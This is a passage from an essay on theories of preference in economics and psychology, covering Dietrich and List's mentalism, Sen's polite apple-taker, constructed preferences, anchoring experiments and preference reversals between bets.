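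Anti-realism, the view that we can use a theory without believing in the unobservable things it mentions, challenges the premise about normal science. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a theory *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things is true. An anti-realist economist could aim for empirical adequacy and have no opinion about whether preferences exist. Dietrich and List think this goes against how scientists normally behave, because scientists don't accept a theory and then pick which of its commitments to believe. Their argument works against an economist who believes in electrons but not in preferences. Someone who suspends judgment about both is at least consistent, though she then has no objection specific to preferences.

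A critic who believes in electrons could still ask for more than commitment. Physicists can detect an electron in very different ways, and the results agree. If every way of finding out what Ana prefers gave the same answer, we'd have a similar reason to think a single thing produced those answers. Whether that happens is an empirical question about people that we can't settle by reading economic theory.

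The last premise is that economics is a normal science. A sceptic could doubt that its theories are good enough for us to infer from them what exists. Dietrich and List expect few economists to make this objection, since they would have to reject their own best theories and explain why. But there are well-known reasons for doubt. Experimenters have found circumstances in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and Dietrich and List deny that a good theory has to represent people as maximising anything.

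They can answer that better theories include preferences too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to fit experimental results that standard theory got wrong. It replaces the usual utility function with a value function, which measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. Guala argues that this changes the shape of people's preferences without changing what a preference is. So Dietrich and List's argument can survive a change of theory, but it may support belief in much less than a fixed ranking. On prospect theory, how much Ana values a cup of tea can depend on whether she sees it as a treat or as something she was about to lose. And if the best theory of car buying turned out to be the shopper's shortcut, the argument would support the reality of her attitudes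 to comfort, speed and price, with no preference between cars explaining her choices.

Even if something real corresponds to the preferences in a model, it might not be a mental state. Dietrich and List say that it plays the role of one, but Thoma (2021) disputes this in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. In her version of the coffee and tea example, she drinks coffee on quiet days and tea before a meeting, and her wish to stay calm already explains the tea. If she also has the much more specific preference that an economist's model needs, her simpler attitudes towards coffee and calm explain at least part of that preference, so treating it as another mental state adds nothing to the explanation. Thoma thinks we should read the model's preferences as patterns of choice and use them to work out the simpler attitudes.

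This is an objection to mentalism about economists' models, but the simpler attitudes are still mental states that help explain what people do. Someone who wanted to know what Thoma cares about could accept the objection and conclude that they should look for a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm rather than a ranking of mornings.

### The guest who takes the smaller apple

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why the dispute between mentalists and behaviourists matters in practice. At home, a man always chooses a larger apple over a smaller one. At a dinner party, his host offers him a large, a medium and a small apple, and he politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples were left, he would take the small one.

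The guest violates an axiom called *contraction consistency*. If someone chooses an option from a menu, and we then remove some of the other options, she should still choose it. In symbols, if x is in C(A), and B is a smaller menu taken from A that still contains x, then x is in C(B). For the guest,

C({large, medium, small}) = {medium} and C({medium, small}) = {small}.

Taking away the large apple should have made no difference, since he wasn't going to eat it. No ranking of apples can produce both choices, because one requires him to strictly prefer medium to small and the other requires the reverse. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference for the same reason.

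Nobody who knows about manners thinks the guest is confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that it is a mistake to test choices for consistency by looking only at the choices. We can't tell whether they are consistent without referring to something else, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

A behaviourist can reply that we have described the options badly. Suppose we distinguish an apple that is the largest on offer from one that is not. The guest then ranks a medium apple that isn't the largest above a small apple that isn't the largest, and ranks both above any apple that is. With all three apples on offer, the medium one ranks highest. Without the large apple, the medium one is the largest, so the small one ranks highest. Under this description, his choices are consistent.

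But if we may describe the options however we like, no choices could ever be inconsistent. We could treat "a medium apple from a plate of three" and "a medium apple from a plate of two" as different options, and do the same for every plate. No option would then appear on two menus, so no choice could violate contraction consistency. Thoma's proposal to include only the features that affect someone's choices partly solves this problem. We could look for those features by experiment, offering the guest four apples or a plate of pears, and find that he keeps avoiding the largest. But we still rely on a mentalist's idea of good manners to decide which features are worth testing, and an experimenter who had never heard of politeness might take a long time to find the right one.

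Even after we have found the right feature, several explanations fit the guest's choices. He may have the preferences described above, and weigh the embarrassment of taking the largest apple against the pleasure of eating it. He may follow a rule, setting the largest apple aside and then taking the biggest of the others. Or he may not care about manners and only want his host to think well of him. All three explanations predict that he takes the medium apple of three and the small one of two. This is *underdetermination*, in which theories that disagree about what can't be observed fit the same observations.

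Further evidence can separate these explanations. If the host leaves the room, a guest who only wanted approval should take the largest apple, and a guest with manners should not. To tell a rule from a preference, we could offer one good apple and a few tiny ones, so that being polite means giving up more. Someone weighing embarrassment against pleasure should take the good apple once the difference is large enough, while someone following a strict rule should not. Guala remarks that moral norms often work like strict rules, making people's behaviour insensitive to what they give up. We could also ask the guest why he passed over the large apple, or see whether the same explanation accounts for what he does with the last biscuit.

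Behaviourists can welcome some of these tests, since what the guest does when he is alone is also a choice. It is harder for them when two explanations imply the same choice in every circumstance. Perhaps his embarrassment is so strong that no apple could outweigh it, and he behaves exactly as if he had a rule. Dietrich and List think there can still be a fact about which explanation is right, because his mental processes would differ, and so would his honest answers about them. They borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A *paramorphic* model reproduces the choices through processes that differ from the chooser's own, while a *homeomorphic* model gets the processes right as well. Dietrich and List want economists to aim for homeomorphic models.

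Underdetermination disappears in one ideal case. If we knew what someone would choose from every menu, there was no uncertainty, her choices satisfied all the standard conditions, and we insisted on explaining them with a single ranking, then exactly one ranking would fit. Dietrich and List accept that it is then mostly a question for metaphysicians whether the ranking is anything more than the choices. A machine that learns from people is never in that position. If it saw the guest only at dinner parties and concluded that he prefers the second-largest apple, it would serve him the wrong one at home.

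### How far this is from behaviourism

Behaviourists who define preference by what people would do take "Ana prefers tea" to describe how she would choose in various situations. Functionalists take it to mean that she has some state, whatever it may be, that leads her to choose in those ways. The two claims are very similar, and Guala suspects that functionalists win the argument by making mentalism too weak to be worth arguing about. The economists who want more psychology in their subject want to find out how people reach decisions, but functionalism began as a way of studying the mind without finding that out.

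Beck defends the functionalist by arguing that preferences, understood as states that produce choices, limit what can be going on inside someone. Suppose Thoma chooses tea before meetings and coffee otherwise. An economist who sees her only on days without meetings gives coffee a higher utility than tea. His utility function fits every choice he has seen, but it is wrong if it is supposed to represent the state that produces her choices, because that state would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. Citing a preference narrows down the processes that could have led to a choice without specifying one, which philosophers call a *program explanation*. The example works against anyone who defines preferences by actual choices, but not against a behaviourist like Clarke, who includes hypothetical choices and would also say that the economist had made a mistake.

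Evidence about feelings makes a better case for a difference. In an example of Guala's that Beck takes up, Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair because he expects that nobody else will, and he is sorry that there won't be a fair. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can describe the difference, since Tony would give if others did and Vince wouldn't. But Tony's regret lets us tell them apart before anyone else gives. If a preference is a mental state connected to a person's other mental states, we'd expect wanting the fair to make Tony both willing to contribute and sad when it falls through. Beck thinks that behaviourists have no plain explanation of why his regret is relevant. They could still use it as a predictor, much as Clarke's Coke researchers use skin measurements, but only after seeing that regret predicts choices.

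To see what is left of the dispute when all behaviour is held fixed, imagine two robots that fetch drinks for themselves. One stores a ranking of drinks and takes the highest one available. The other looks up its choice in an enormous list, which its builder filled in by copying what the first robot would do with every possible menu in every possible situation. The two robots would always make the same choice in the same situation, so a behaviourist has to say that they have the same preferences. So does a functionalist who thinks that a preference is anything that produces the right actions from the right information.

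Functionalists who want to deny this have to add a condition about internal workings. They might require a single stored item that affects many choices, so that changing it changes them all. Moving tea down the first robot's ranking alters its choices on thousands of menus, while making the same change in the second robot would mean editing thousands of entries. This condition fits Beck's argument that to change Ana's preference for tea, we would have to change something that lies behind both her choice of drink and her choice between gambles. Dietrich and List can accept such a condition, because on their view playing the role is only a sign of a mental state, and the second robot might play the role without having the state.

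Adding this condition clearly distinguishes mentalism from behaviourism, but it also makes mentalism a claim about how people's minds work, which could be false. The car shopper doesn't meet the condition because no single stored preference between X and Y is responsible for her choices. I expect real people to meet it for some things, such as a lasting dislike of bitterness, and not for others.

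### Minds and brains

Gul and Pesendorfer often treat "mental" and "neural" as the same thing, and Dietrich and List think this confusion makes mindless economics look more attractive than it is. Dietrich and List agree that economists shouldn't try to replace decision theory with a theory of neurons, but they think this only justifies a "brainless economics", which can still refer to mental states.

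They accept that the physical facts fix all the others, so Ana's preferences couldn't be different unless something physical were different too. Philosophers call this *supervenience*. The best explanation of what she does may still not be a physical one. When a cat comes into the kitchen as its owner prepares food, we could in principle trace signals from its nose through its brain to its legs, but it's much more useful to say that the cat wants to eat and thinks there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict at once that it will go there. Predicting this from the signals would take an enormous amount of new information.

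Many different patterns of brain activity could also amount to the same preference, as Tony's three refusals of pizza suggest. Someone who described each refusal neuron by neuron might miss what they had in common. Brain measurements can still be evidence, and researchers have looked for signals of value in the brain. If scans showed that the dinner guest never compares the largest apple with the others, we would have reason to think he follows a rule. His rule would still be about manners, and thinking about manners would be a better way to predict what he will do with the last biscuit than thinking about neurons.

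## Preference constructed when it is asked for

Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about what Ana's preference for tea is, but they mostly assume that she has it before anyone offers her a drink. Many psychologists doubt this. Slovic begins his review of their work with a story, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires who represent three views of preference. The first calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, people have preferences the way they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can. The second calls pitches as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences the way they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people often construct their preferences when asked for them.

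Slovic thinks the evidence fits the last umpire best, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses or surgical treatments. People work out their preferences among such options on the spot instead of reading them off a "master list". John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson call someone who does this an "adaptive decision maker". She switches between several ways of deciding, depending on how complicated the task is, how much time she has and how the question is worded. She might ignore differences that seem minor, decide by the most important feature alone, or think of a further feature that makes one option look clearly better. Guala's car shopper uses a shortcut of this kind.

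### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that people construct their preferences has versions of very different strength, and evidence for one version may do little to support another.

*Weak constructivism* holds that people assemble their answers from stable ingredients. When someone asks Ana what she would like to drink, she combines a lasting dislike of bitterness with a lasting wish to save money. There could still be a fact about which drink she prefers. Similarly, most people have to work out 17 × 23, but every correct method gives 391. If Ana reached the same ranking however anyone asked, it would be reasonable to say that she preferred tea all along, even if she had never compared the drinks.

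*Moderate constructivism* holds that people have stable preferences only between familiar options. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe most researchers as holding a middle view like this, in which consumers construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product. Ana might have a settled preference between tea and coffee but none between two pension plans.

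*Strong constructivism* holds that there is no fact about which option someone prefers before she is asked. Different ways of asking lead her to different answers, and nothing about her makes one of them correct. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people may have nothing to maximise, because they have many goals that cannot be measured on a common scale. He thinks that people act as problem solvers and that they should.

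To establish strong constructivism, researchers must therefore show that people build their answers, that those answers vary with the way of asking, and that there is no good reason to treat any one answer as the person's real preference. Experiments can show that answers vary, but the third claim is much harder to establish.

### Weights that depend on the question

In 1975 Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until the two were equally good, a task called *matching*. One pair was two baseball players described by their batting averages and home runs. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had matched. If they had valued the options equally, their choices should have shown no pattern, but they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important feature, such as the player with the higher batting average.

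Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic turned this finding into a model in 1988. Suppose each option has two attributes, x and y. When someone answers by elicitation method r, the value of an option to her is

Vᵣ(x, y) = αᵣ f(x) + βᵣ g(y).

The functions f and g, which convert the attributes into value, are the same for every method, but the weights αᵣ and βᵣ depend on the method, so the model is called *contingent weighting*. According to the *prominence hypothesis*, if x is the more important attribute, the ratio α/β is larger when people choose than when they match.

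They tested this with a road-safety problem in which about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents. Programme X would reduce this to 500 and cost $55 million a year, while programme Y would reduce it to 570 and cost $12 million. X costs $550,000 for each life saved and Y costs $400,000. When respondents had to choose, 67 per cent chose X.

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Suppose the cost of X is missing and a respondent writes $33 million. She thinks X at $33 million is as good as Y, so she should choose Y if X costs $55 million. Only 4 per cent of the choices inferred this way favoured X.

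In the model, let f be the number of lives saved and g the millions of dollars spent, as a negative number. X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, so X has the higher value when 70αᵣ > 43βᵣ, or when αᵣ/βᵣ is above about 0.61. This ratio is how many millions of dollars the respondent would spend to save one more life. The respondent who wrote $33 million was willing to spend an extra $21 million to save 70 more lives, so her ratio was 0.3. If it rises to 0.8 when she chooses, the 70 lives are worth $56 million to her and she picks X. She cares about both lives and money throughout, but she trades them off at a different rate when she chooses.

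According to Slovic, a choice encourages people to pick whichever option is best on the most important attribute, because this takes less effort than making a trade-off and is easier to justify to themselves and others. Filling in a missing number requires people to think about quantities, so they give cost more attention.

Different people did the choosing and the matching, but the gap between 67 and 4 per cent is far too large to be explained by differences between the groups, so the answers clearly depended on the method. It is less clear that neither method measured what people really preferred. Slovic compares choice to a pan balance and matching to a sliding scale. If these two instruments disagreed about which of two stones was heavier, we would conclude that at least one was faulty and look for a third. A mentalist could argue that matching measures preferences better because it makes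 people consider the cost. She could also argue that choice is better, because people may know that lives matter more to them than money without being able to put a price on a life. Contingent weighting is compatible with both arguments and with strong constructivism.

### Coherent arbitrariness

If people lack a settled preference, an irrelevant number might influence their answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this on 55 business students in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed the students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might determine whether they bought something.

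On average, the fifth of the students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. The digits significantly affected what students would pay for every product. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the great majority valued the better wine above the ordinary one. The students seemed to know how the products compared, but not what each was worth to them in dollars.

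Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a shopper starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose hers is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. She could accept or reject the ordinary wine at $25, and for whatever reason she accepts. That answer constrains the rest, because if the ordinary wine is worth at least $25, the better one must be worth more. Her prices are in a sensible order but depend on an arbitrary starting point, so Ariely and colleagues call the pattern *coherent arbitrariness*.

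One objection is that people rarely have to price a keyboard without knowing what shops charge. The next experiment therefore used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, 132 people from MIT named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. Those who started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who started with 10. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds, even though by then they knew what the noise was like.

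In another experiment, groups of six to eight people started with an offer of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against one another for the chance to be paid to listen. The bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups that started with a dollar stayed well above those that started with 10 cents. So people who agree on a price after trading may only have come to share an arbitrary number.

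Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to be consistent with them would never violate transitivity, even if her first choice had been arbitrary. Her choices could pass Afriat's test of revealed preference even though she had no preference before she began. They also cite the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that shoppers choosing at random among the baskets they could afford would still buy less of a product, on average, when its price rose.

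In a version with ten times the stakes, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and people with low numbers asked for $3.55. But the numbers made no significant difference to how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. This suggests that people had a fairly stable view of how unpleasant the noise was but no stable exchange rate between noise and money.

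The problem also arises without money. Students at Berkeley chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered a minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), go further, reporting that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample. This comes closest to strong constructivism, because if Ana can't tell whether she would pay for an experience or want payment for it, she has no settled preference between having it and not having it.

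Later experiments found smaller effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 people. Participants who saw the high number asked for 1.29 times as much as those who saw the low one, compared with 1.5 times in the original. They warned that the first striking result on a question is often a false positive, especially when samples are small and many researchers are studying it. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

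The size of the effect seems to depend on whether people think the number is informative. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low numbers asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis also found essentially no effect when people could see that the number was random. Social security numbers are random too, but in a study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants thought theirs was informative.

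*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low starting numbers moved people's judgments apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, and that the effect stayed large after correcting for unpublished failures. This is limited evidence against the previous claim because the meta-analysis covers numerical judgments of all kinds. Someone who misjudges the length of a river has made a mistake about the river, which tells us little about her preferences.

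So it is doubtful that a plainly meaningless number sets what people will pay, but a more modest version of the finding still holds. People can reasonably treat a suggested price for wine as a hint about what shops charge. In the noise experiment, people had already heard what they were pricing, and the experimenter's suggestion still changed how much they asked for. They would have had little reason to take the hint if they had a firm price in mind.

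### Whether there is something to discover

The economist Charles Plott argued the opposite in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis* says that each person has coherent preferences that her early choices may fail to reveal. Someone facing an unfamiliar task is prone to biases, but with enough practice and enough at stake, she makes considered choices that reflect what she preferred all along. On this view, the experiments mostly show how people behave before they have worked out what they want.

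Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used rationality to explain the choices that fitted his theory and psychology to explain the rest. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts Kahneman's analogy with eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance on clear days too. The same mechanism produces both accurate judgments and errors, so a theory that explained only the errors would be poor psychology. Contingent weighting meets Kahneman's standard because it applies the same process whether or not two methods of eliciting a preference give the same answer.

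Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis and found that violations of standard theory often persisted when people had repeated experience with real money at stake. Slovic reports that the mismatch between choosing and pricing bets disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but such penalties could teach people to be consistent without uncovering any preferences they already had. A better test is to give similar people different starting points. If experience uncovers their own preferences, the starting point should gradually stop mattering, but it did not in the noise experiment. In the Amsterdam experiment, after people had traded the wine with one another, their valuations moved towards the average of their trading group, and they gave more weight to their own earlier valuations when they had traded with one person than with seven.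 They may have been learning what the wine would fetch, but people discovering their own tastes would have no particular reason to move closer to their trading partners.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson offered a different defence of stable preferences in 2008, arguing that people have *inherent preferences*, which can lie dormant until people encounter something that satisfies them. On this view, experiments that vary only the wording or the set of options exaggerate how much people construct their preferences, because they don't measure the lasting tastes that decide whether someone will like a product at all. For example, Ana has never tried mint tea, but her sense of taste may already determine that she would enjoy it.

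Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne responded by shifting the question to what makes preferences stable. Simonson's examples also don't establish a ranking. Even if Ana would enjoy mint tea, she might not choose it over black tea when the mint tea costs more and takes longer to brew. Her sense of taste looks like one of the lasting ingredients that weak constructivism allows, and Simonson makes a good case that such ingredients matter more than the experiments suggest.

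Kahneman thought people can have a preference even when their answers conflict. In a 2015 email to Sugden, he described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who had refused to replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while people who considered the lost cash first stuck with buying. Kahneman took this to mean that they regarded one answer as more truly theirs.

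He contrasted this with a problem about an epidemic, in which people's choice between a safe and a risky programme depends on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. When he showed people their conflicting answers, they were dumbfounded and could not say which was right. "Preference is gone," he wrote. These observations were informal, and Sugden doubts that people's judgments about their true selves are any more stable than their other judgments. But the observations suggest that strong constructivism could be true of some questions and false of others, and that one way to find out is to show people their inconsistency and see whether they can resolve it.

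When people can't settle on a preference themselves, whoever asks them about it helps to form it. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that those who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty here for medicine. A doctor who lays out the options so that a patient can decide for herself is supposed to respect the patient's preference, but the doctor may be helping to form it, and must do so without dominating the patient. AI systems that ask people what they want could be in the same position.

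### Neither a fixed pattern nor a stored ranking

A behaviourist can reply that only choices count. On Clarke's definition, the 67 per cent who chose programme X prefer it, and the missing numbers people fill in are only poor evidence of what they would choose. This deals with the road-safety problem but not with the epidemic, where both conflicting answers are choices. The behaviourist could say that "200 people live" and "400 people die" are different options, much as she distinguished the largest apple from the others. People's choices would then form a stable pattern, but they would rank descriptions of the programmes rather than the programmes themselves.

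A mentalist faces a different problem, because an evaluation that exists only while a respondent answers one question can't last from one choice to the next, as Ana's preference for tea was supposed to. The evaluation is still a state of mind that explains the respondent's choice of X, and it may even count as a preference on Hausman's definition.

The ingredients of a preference might exist before anyone asks for it. The road-safety respondents presumably already cared about lives and public money, and these attitudes help to explain both what they chose and what they wrote. They are much like the simpler attitudes that Thoma looks for behind an economist's ranking. Someone who holds that the simpler attitudes are also constructed would have to explain why nearly all of the business students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. But the respondents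 may not have had a rate at which they would trade lives for millions of dollars, and without one they would have had no ranking of X and Y for anyone to find.

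## Preference reversals as a test for one underlying preference

In the road-safety problem, some people chose between the programmes and others filled in a missing number, so no one person gave inconsistent answers. In preference-reversal experiments, the same person answers both kinds of question about the same options. Psychologists and economists have used these experiments for more than fifty years to test whether a single ranking determines both what people choose and what they say things are worth.

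### A likely small win and an unlikely large one

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes a pair of bets that several early experiments used. The *P-bet*, named for its high probability of winning, offers 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance in 36 of losing $1. The *$-bet* offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. The average payoff is $3.86 for the P-bet and $3.85 for the $-bet, so neither is much better on average.

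Participants choose which of the two bets they would rather play, and they also price each bet on its own. Many experimenters collect the prices with a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised in 1964. A participant imagines that she owns the bet and states the lowest price she would accept for it. She then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that amount, and otherwise she plays it. She has no reason to misstate her price. If the bet is worth $3 to her and she asks for $4, she may end up playing it when she could have sold it for $3.50. If she asks for $2, she may have to sell it for $2.50.

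Suppose Ana picks the P-bet over the $-bet, then prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. Her prices imply that she finds the P-bet as good as $3 and the $-bet as good as $5. She prefers $5 to $3, so by transitivity she prefers the $-bet, yet she chose the P-bet. This is a *standard reversal*. In a *non-standard reversal*, someone picks the $-bet but puts a higher price on the P-bet. If one transitive ranking produced all of Ana's answers, she would always put the higher price on the bet she picks. So either her preferences are not transitive, or her choices and prices don't express the same preferences, which would violate procedure invariance.

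People also make mistakes, so some reversals would occur even if everyone had a single ranking. Suppose 700 people in 1,000 prefer the P-bet and the other 300 prefer the $-bet. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake in each task, by choosing the bet they like less or giving it the higher price. Of the 700, 700 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 63 will choose correctly and price wrongly. Of the 300, 300 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 27 will choose wrongly and price correctly. That makes 90 standard reversals, and the same reasoning gives 90 non-standard ones.

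More generally, let p be the share of people who prefer the P-bet, r the chance of slipping when choosing and s the chance of slipping when pricing. Standard reversals then exceed non-standard ones by

(2p − 1)(s − r)

as a share of everyone. If slips are equally common in both tasks, the difference is zero, however many reversals there are in total. If pricing is harder, noise can produce some asymmetry. With no slips in choosing and a one-in-four chance of slipping in pricing, the 1,000 people would produce 175 standard reversals and 75 non-standard ones. But as long as people slip less than half the time, most people can't prefer the P-bet while most put a higher price on the $-bet. For these reasons, Braga treats the asymmetry, and not the total, as the challenge to rational choice theory.

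In an experiment Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1968, people's choices between bets mostly followed the probabilities, while their prices mostly followed the amounts to win. They therefore paired a bet with better odds with one offering a bigger prize, and expected people to choose the first but price the second higher more often than the reverse. In their 1971 experiments, people who stated selling prices for imaginary bets made this standard reversal in 42.5 per cent of cases and the opposite one in 3.1 per cent. With buying prices, the figures were 27.1 and 12.7 per cent, and when people played for real, they were 32.1 and 4.8 per cent. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so the effect is hard to attribute to inexperience or a lack of real stakes.

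### The attempt to explain the effect away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott responded in 1979 with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". Imaginary bets gave people no reason to think hard, and even in the 1971 experiment with real play, people had won points without knowing their exact dollar value. Winning money along the way might also have made participants more willing to take risks. The question "What is the least you would sell this for?" might have prompted people to haggle by naming a high price.

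Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money, with one randomly chosen answer determining what each person played or sold. When people chose a P-bet, they put a higher price on the $-bet 56 per cent of the time in the flat-fee group and 70 per cent of the time in the real-money group. These are shares of P-bet choices, so they are not comparable with the 1971 figures, which are shares of all choices. Non-standard reversals were again rare. To remove the temptation to haggle, Grether and Plott also asked some people what exact amount of money would be as good as the bet, and found about as many reversals. They concluded that preference reversal remained.

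Other economists found that experimental conditions affected how often people reversed. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel divided 2,000 Swiss francs among 84 people in proportion to their winnings. Participants reversed 45 per cent of P-bet choices, compared with 67 per cent for the same bets in Grether and Plott's study. Practice reduced reversals slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Robert Reilly told some participants the average payoff of each bet. This reduced reversals significantly, but they remained common. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

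### Intransitive preferences or wrong prices

Ana's prices could be accurate reports of circular preferences. She might prefer the $-bet to a sure $3.50, $3.50 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Such cycles are possible in *regret theory*, which David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the early 1980s, because people give disproportionate weight to large differences between what they might get and what they might have had. When Ana compares the $-bet with $3.50, the large difference is between $16 and $3.50, which favours the bet. When she compares the P-bet with $3.50, winning would get her only 50 cents more, and the large difference is between $3.50 and losing a dollar, which favours the sure money.

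The pricing method could also cause preference reversals. Since a random offer decides what happens, stating a price means entering a more complicated gamble. The method elicits true values only from people who satisfy the *independence axiom*, which requires that someone's preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Someone who violates this axiom could have one transitive ranking and still state prices that don't reflect it.

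Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, set out to separate these explanations. They avoided the problem with the pricing method by telling participants that they would play either the bet they had picked from a pair or the bet they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices mattered, so someone with a single ranking just had to price her preferred bet higher. People still picked one bet and put a higher price on the other.

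To separate intransitivity from wrong prices, Tversky and colleagues added a sure sum, fixed in advance. Li and Loomes (2022) explain the method in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. Suppose the sum was $3.50, between Ana's prices of $3 for the P-bet and $5 for the $-bet. The experimenters also asked her to choose between each bet and $3.50. Since she had already picked the P-bet over the $-bet, her two new choices pointed to one of four causes of her reversal.

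| $-bet or $3.50 | P-bet or $3.50 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $3.50 | Her choices are intransitive |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| $3.50 | P-bet | She did both |

Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of the reversals to overpricing the $-bet and no more than 10 per cent to intransitivity. Most of the rest involved underpricing the P-bet.

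They explain the overpricing by *scale compatibility*, meaning that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is an amount of money, so the prize gets more weight when people set prices than when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that this might happen because people start from the prize and adjust downwards too little. Suppose Ana values each bet at its average payoff but makes only four-fifths of the adjustment. For the $-bet, she should come down by $12.15 from $16, but she comes down by $9.72 and prices it at $6.28. For the P-bet, she should come down by 14 cents from $4, and she ends up at $3.89. She makes the same proportional error on both bets, but overprices the $-bet by $2.43 and the P-bet by only about 3 cents.

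Scale compatibility should also apply to options without gambling. Tversky and colleagues asked people about hypothetical delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. For this pair, 57 per cent chose the earlier payment, but many of them put a higher cash value on the later one, and the reversal rate was 49 per cent. The compatibility account predicts this, because people should give more weight to the larger sum when they answer in money.

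### Noise and what it leaves over

Tversky and colleagues asked people each question only once, but people often change their answers when asked again. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, show how these changes can make transitive people look intransitive. Suppose 100 people consider both bets worth the same sum of money, but their choices involving the $-bet are more erratic. If offered a slightly larger sum, each might have a 27 per cent chance of taking the $-bet over it, a 93 per cent chance of taking the sum over the P-bet and a 50 per cent chance of taking the P-bet over the $-bet. Multiplying these gives 12.6 per cent, so 12 or 13 people would choose in a circle. Only two or three would choose in the opposite circle (0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73), so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that many people have circular preferences.

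Loomes and Pogrebna therefore repeated their questions. In their main experiment, 184 people considered two bets, an 80 per cent chance of £12 and a 25 per cent chance of £50. Each person chose eight times between the two bets, and four times between each bet and each whole-pound sum from £4 to £11. Loomes and Pogrebna used how often a person chose a bet over each sum to estimate the sum that person found equally good. Each person also stated the value of each bet directly four times by moving a slider that always started at zero, with the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method as the incentive.

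When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from repeated choices, only 13 of 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the standard direction. When they used the median of each person's stated values, 117 people made standard reversals and one made a non-standard reversal. In most of their direct choices, 144 people picked the P-bet, yet 156 put a higher value on the $-bet. Random mistakes could not have reversed that majority.

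These people weren't close to indifferent either, since 102 of the 117 picked the P-bet all eight times. 85 people did so while valuing the $-bet above £12, the most that the P-bet could pay. Regret theory can't accommodate that combination, even though it allows circular preferences.

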